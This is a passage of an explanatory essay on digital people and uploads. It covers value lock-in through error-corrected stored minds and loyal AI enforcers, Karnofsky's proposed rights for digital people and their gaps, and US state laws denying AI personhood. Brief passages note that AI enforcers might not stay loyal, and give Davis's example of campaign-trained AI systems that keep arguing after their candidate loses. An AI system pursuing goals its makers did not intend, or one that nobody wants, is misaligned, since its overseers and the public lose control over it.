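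An institution could preserve its values by storing an entire mind that understood them. Writing preserves values less well because readers can't question the writer. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions, and digital error correction could keep it intact.

The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies and let the majority overrule any that go wrong. Suppose each copy has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing in a given period, independently of the others, and that the system repairs failed copies by majority vote at the end of the period. With three copies, the system loses the information only if at least two fail in the same period:

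3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.000003.

With five copies, at least three must fail, and the chance is about 10*p*<sup>3</sup>, or one in 100 million.

| Copies | Chance of loss per period | Average wait before a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 periods |
| 3 | 3 in 1 million | about 330,000 periods |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million periods |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | about 29 billion periods |

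If a period is one year, seven copies would on average last about twice as long as the universe has existed so far.

These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. Suppose a design flaw also has a one-in-a-million chance per period of ruining every copy at once. The average wait with seven copies then drops from 29 billion periods to about a million, and adding more copies barely helps. In a comment on the analysis, Finnveden gives the example of a magnetic hard drive left alone for a billion years, where error correction can't save the data if the whole drive loses its magnetism. Spreading the copies across different places would protect them from a meteor, but not from a fault they all share.

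The calculation is even less reliable against deliberate attack, because an attacker can cause failures that would be unlikely to coincide by chance. If the copies run the same software, a method of breaking into one will probably work on all of them. The attacker might also corrupt the program that counts the votes, which would then "repair" the healthy copies to match the damaged one.

### Keeping the enforcers loyal

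Even perfect storage doesn't guarantee that an institution will keep its values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction prevents accidental changes to data but not changes that come from a mind working properly. An official may change her mind as she learns about the world, even if her data is never corrupted.

Their solution is for the institution to start a fresh copy of a mind with the old values whenever a difficult question comes up, and tell it only what it needs to know. The institution could also brief several copies differently and compare their answers, or have less-informed copies check the reasoning of better-informed ones. Karnofsky's reset software would need this kind of judgment to recognize a change of power. If certain arguments kept changing the copies' minds, a sufficiently cautious institution could ban those arguments, and in the extreme case stop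 all progress in philosophy.

Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to be better enforcers than digital people. Copies of one person might come into conflict, since each would care about its own happiness and people's values change over time. This is a problem for Karnofsky's idea that rulers could police a society with copies of themselves, because copies of an ambitious dictator would be ambitious too. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that constantly resetting and testing human minds would raise severe ethical problems, though an unscrupulous regime might do it anyway.

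"AGI and Lock-In" assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. To prevent disruption, the institution could store everything it needed to rebuild itself in many places, so that no local disaster could destroy it. It could also use loyal AI systems to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, starting a rival power or escaping into space. The paper's main uncertainty here is whether a hack could do worldwide damage to such a centralized system. But assuming dominance sets aside most of Hanson's objection, because the argument shows how a regime without rivals might last, not how likely any regime is to get rid of its rivals.

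They think the arguments about storing values and preventing disruption are solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. Nobody yet knows how to reliably align advanced AI with its makers' intentions, although lock-in would require only human-level systems, and a dominant institution could take its time solving the problem. They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology. To last billions or trillions of years, it would also have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it, survive any unknown physical events, and deal with aliens who might be stronger. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

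80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, is more doubtful in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that a real regime would last forever. It thinks most long-lasting forms of totalitarianism would eventually end, but that preventing them is still worth substantial effort because of the suffering they would cause while they lasted.

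## What rights did Karnofsky propose, and would they be enough?

Karnofsky's answer to abusive owners and permanent dictatorships is to give digital people human rights before either can take hold. He makes the case in a few sentences spread across the two essays and offers no draft law. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Digital people would be conscious and would matter as much as we do.
2. Whoever controls a digital person's virtual environment could have almost unlimited power over her.
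3. Without rules to stop them, some controllers would use this power to experiment on people, force them to work, or make themselves permanent rulers.
4. The first arrangements for a world of digital people could irreversibly determine whether it turns out very good or very bad.
5. Therefore basic rights for all digital people, with effective enforcement, should be in force from the start.

Step 4 is the reason rights are urgent. Someone who agrees with Hanson that competition would eventually break up a frozen regime can still accept the other steps and conclude that digital people need rights. Introducing those rights late would then harm the people who lived before they arrived, but not everyone who came after. In the final section of *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky treats basic rights as the minimum for a good outcome.

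### The protections in the FAQ

The only detailed account of these rights is a story in *Digital People FAQ* about the first few tens of thousands of people to upload themselves. A private company owns their server, but "prescient regulation" gives them several protections:

- **Legal personhood.** They have full legal rights and are not the property of their creators or the server company.
- **A prepaid hosting contract.** Each can count on existing until at least 100 years after the biological original's birth.
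- **Information.** They know that they are digital, what is going on and how to contact key people. At first, only adults can make digital copies of themselves.
- **A decent starting environment.** It has ample virtual food and water, and nobody inflicts violence or suffering on them.
- **Money.** Each has a bank account with something in it, and can earn more.
- **Consent to changes.** The server owner can't significantly alter the environment unless the people living in it agree.
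- **A way out.** The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.
- **Rights for copies.** A copy has rights of its own and owes its creator nothing. Anyone who makes one must first guarantee it a reasonably long life.

Karnofsky says he skewed the story "somewhat to the optimistic side" so that it wouldn't immediately become a dystopia, and that nothing else in the piece depends on it. A gap in its list of rights therefore doesn't refute his argument. But the list is the closest thing to a bill of rights in either essay, and testing it against hard cases shows what a real law would have to add.

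### Gaps in the rules

If a digital person's contract runs out and she can't pay for another, the FAQ allows the owner to stop running her, so he can end her life without breaking any rule.

Many people could end up in her position. Like Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that copying could push wages down to the cost of running a worker. (Shulman also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*; Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence.) They add that these wages could be too low to support older, "obsolete" digital minds, and that owners would have reason to erase those minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. The pioneers in Karnofsky's story would be among the first to become obsolete.

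One improvement would be to make the owner store her file instead of deleting it, so that someone could restart her later. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly suggest preserving the saved states of early AI systems now and compensating those systems once it is safe to do so. Storage would cost far less than running her, but she would depend on a stranger being generous enough to restart her, and someone could steal the file in the meantime.

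Even a valid contract guarantees less than it seems to, because it measures time by the calendar and doesn't set a running speed. Someone scanned at 40 would be entitled to 60 years, but if the owner ran her at a thousandth of normal speed to save money, she would experience only about 22 days. A better contract would guarantee a minimum amount of experienced time and let her choose the speed.

The right to stop existing lets digital people escape an unbearable life, but a dishonest owner could abuse it. An owner who has been paid in advance for the whole contract saves money on computing whenever someone asks to stop. Karnofsky's list doesn't prevent him from talking to a digital person every day about how pointless her life is, and if she then asks to stop, he must grant the request even if he manipulated her into it. A law could require a short waiting period and a private interview with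 somebody the owner doesn't pay, as long as she got relief from any suffering while she waited.

If a digital person asks to be stopped, her owner's duty is only to stop running her, which leaves open whether he must also delete her saved files. If he kept one from the week before she asked, he could start her again and she wouldn't remember asking.

A larger gap is that the list has no express rule about changing her memories, moods or desires, although the owner needs consent to change her environment. Full legal rights might cover some of this, since a court could treat an unwanted edit as a kind of assault. Edits she agrees to are harder to deal with. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of a new motive, and that the motive may then make them unwilling to remove it. Asking the edited person whether she is happy with the result is therefore a poor way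 to judge the edit.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of her observe the effects of the edit and then approve or veto it. This is ingenious because the judge has her old values and can see the results. But it conflicts with Karnofsky's rule that copies have their own rights. While the earlier version deliberates, two people are running, and a veto that deletes the edited one ends the life of somebody who may want to continue. To respect both rules, the law would have to let the edited version live on as a separate person, which makes the test expensive and means that a veto can't fully undo the edit. A veto could still stop an employer from making the same edit to everyone else.

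### Hidden servers and hostile governments

The rules already forbid running a stolen scan on a hidden server, since the copy is a legal person whom nobody informed, paid or asked for consent. But nobody who could enforce the rules knows that she exists.

Finding her would be difficult. If the FAQ's best guess about computing power is right, many private buyers could afford a suitable machine. The police would also have to check slower machines, because a computer with enough memory but a hundredth of the speed could still run her more slowly, and she might not notice from inside.

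Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They compare software piracy in a world with digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking, and think these minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. To preserve the owner's privacy, they propose a digital inspector with full access to the machine. It would report whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked.

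Publishing the inspector's code wouldn't stop a suspect from deceiving it. If the inspector runs on the suspect's own computer, he controls what it perceives, just as he controls what his victims perceive, and he could show it a machine with no sign of wrongdoing. The inspector would need to run on hardware he hadn't tampered with and have an independent way to confirm that it had seen everything. Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. They also call for better cybersecurity, which could prevent thefts, but they don't give a design for a server that could keep a person's file safe from the server's own operator.

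A government with the power to inspect every computer could also find every digital person, which makes the last hard case worse. In Karnofsky's story about lock-in, the abuser is the state. The FAQ makes such abuse easier than it needs to be by letting large groups of digital people form virtual states that set and change their own regulations. Any right on the list can be repealed, and nobody has an explicit right to leave. Filling these gaps would achieve little if only the government that wanted to break the rules could enforce them.

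Leaving is also less of an escape for a digital person than for a refugee today. The state could let her transfer to a foreign server but keep a copy of her, who would remember preparing to leave and still be under the state's control.

One remedy is to divide control before any government turns hostile. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to supervise AI security forces jointly, so that no faction can use them for a coup. They also discuss AI enforcers built to uphold a treaty or constitution, and copied exactly so that their commitment stays intact. Two parties who distrust each other could build such an enforcer together, although this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other. They acknowledge that the same technology could enforce minority rights or "tyrannical rule," so the outcome depends heavily on who writes the first constitution.

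### Votes for a billion copies

Full legal rights would normally include the vote, and the FAQ gives copies rights of their own. In his 2023 overview, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky writes that if someone can quickly copy a digital person billions of times, and every copy votes, that "could be a recipe for trouble." He asks whether the answer is to restrict copying, restrict voting, or do something else.

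Karnofsky also asks whether the law should let people create digital minds that will predictably support a particular party or suffer a lot, and how much suffering would be too much. He imagines someone creating billions of minds to promote communism or libertarianism. If those minds could reproduce, they might change the future drastically. He doesn't answer these questions. He calls his discussion "very unsatisfying" and argues for settling good principles before the new minds start to multiply.

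The FAQ's prepaid contracts would limit copying somewhat by making it expensive, but how expensive depends on the price of computing. Finnveden and colleagues' estimates imply a range of $1 to $2,400 a year per copy. At the low end, a 60-year contract would cost $60, so adding a million voters would cost $60 million, which a rich candidate could afford. At the high end, it would cost $144 billion.

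Shulman and Bostrom also propose changing the voting rules. Someone who copies herself might have to share her single vote with her copies. If she made 999, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so she would gain no voting power. They also suggest that creators post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that the state ration reproduction with permits. They argue that humans would accept such limits on themselves if they could produce a baby every few minutes from garden debris.

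Vote-sharing removes the incentive to copy, but it is hard on the copies. A copy who has lived independently for 40 years, with her own job, friends and opinions, would still have a thousandth of a vote because of something her creator did. The rule would also have to cover more than exact copies, because couples in Karnofsky's story can have children whose minds are hybrids of their own. At a thousand times human speed, a child would turn 18 in less than a week.

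Bostrom and Shulman accept that this kind of unequal treatment needs a defense. They hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. But they argue that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage people from making them. That argument is plausible for voting, but it would be a poor reason to weaken protections against torture or forced labor, because a billion people can have those protections without reducing anyone else's.

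They hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. But consent isn't always enough, because a creator can engineer it, or one unusually compliant individual can copy itself until it forms "an enormous exploited underclass." They would therefore regulate reproduction to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough, and avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable even if it would approve of its own creation. This answers one of Karnofsky's questions in principle, but they don't say where the law should draw the line.

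They are more tolerant of designing what a mind wants. Parents who genetically engineered a child's loyalties would be overriding what the child would otherwise have become, but the programmer of a new mind has to choose some set of motives, and could perhaps choose ones that cause no inner conflict. This defense doesn't apply to uploads, because an upload already has the original person's motives, and a programmer who replaced them would be overriding someone, as the parents would.

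### Do human rights fit minds that aren't human?

Zack Davis thinks lists like Bostrom and Shulman's rely too heavily on human categories. In his *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, he argues that our ideas of rights, consent and exploitation developed among creatures that evolved needs of their own and therefore resent serving a master. People who build a mind from scratch also choose its motives, and so determine what it would consent to and what would count as abusing it.

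Davis imagines a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue for its candidate on social media. The candidate loses, but the systems carry on arguing. He asks whether anyone may remove them from the site if they have moral status. Davis thinks free speech is the wrong way to approach this question. Being unable to post is much less bad for a human than being unable to breathe, but the two might feel much the same to a mind shaped by a billion rounds of training on political advertising. Consent doesn't help either, since these systems are doing what they want to do. The problem is that their makers gave them a goal that nobody else wants them to achieve.

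One of the paper's two authors replied that the list was "the wreckage of an abandoned book project," published as a working outline. He guessed that analogies with humans work poorly here, but suspected that reasoning from first principles might be just as error-prone. He saw some value in trying both.

Davis's criticism is convincing for designed minds but much weaker for uploads. A scanned human would still fear death, want company and hate captivity, so human rights would fit her about as well as they fit us. But Karnofsky expects digital people to become quite unlike today's humans, possibly very soon, so protections written for the first generation might suit few of their successors. A law to protect those successors would have to regulate what their creators may make them want, because the wants they reported would mostly reflect their creators' choices.

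### Would the law protect an upload today?

Nobody has made an upload yet, and no statute in force in late 2026 appears to give uploads any rights. But some US states have passed laws that would probably deny uploads legal personhood.

Tennessee's law is the clearest. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) summarizes the law, enacted in April 2026, as excluding artificial intelligence, an algorithm, "a software program," computer hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) reproduces the bill filed in 2025, which had the same list. The law firm Orrick describes the law as also excluding AI from "human being," "life" and "natural person." An upload is a mind running as software, so under either description, a Tennessee law that protects "a person" would not protect her.

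The bill's sponsors had AI systems in mind, not uploads. According to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they were worried about AI systems running for office and leading companies, and about deaths linked to AI companions.

Idaho and Utah use vaguer terms. Idaho's 2022 statute, in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood," but defines neither term. The Utah Legislature's (2024) law bars government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects and other listed things. It doesn't define artificial intelligence either.

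A lawyer for an upload could argue that the upload's intelligence isn't artificial, because it came from a human brain, and that a thinking person isn't an inanimate object. The state could reply that engineers built the simulation and that the computer running it isn't alive. FindLaw's *Utah Code § 63G-32-101. Definitions* defines "human being" as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which would help the state because a simulated brain doesn't obviously belong to a biological species. A court would probably rule against the upload in both states, but the wording leaves more room for doubt than Tennessee's. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenges the Utah law partly for vagueness, in a case that was still pending in June 2026.

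According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), North Dakota legislators removed such a ban from their bill before passing it and left only a general definition of "person," though the state often appears on lists of those with bans. Other proposals had not become law at last report. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it was still awaiting action in April (LegiList, *HB 3546*, 2026). A bill in the Ohio Legislature would go further and declare that no AI system may be considered conscious. If courts applied that to an upload, evidence that she was suffering would make no legal difference.

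A state that denied uploads legal personhood could still outlaw tormenting them, just as cruelty laws protect animals, which aren't legal persons either. Such a law might secure the decent environment on Karnofsky's list, but it wouldn't let an upload own a bank account, sign a hosting contract or sue an owner who broke that contract. An upload might get some of these rights indirectly through a company, since corporations remain legal persons. But the rights would belong to the company, and whoever controlled it could use them against the upload.

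Legislatures can repeal these laws but are not required to reconsider them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts such laws or bills in at least nine states and finds that none includes an expiry date or a process for scientific review. It recommends adding a ten-year limit, or a mandatory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Either would suit uploads well, because the first uploads would not have a vote to use in seeking repeal.
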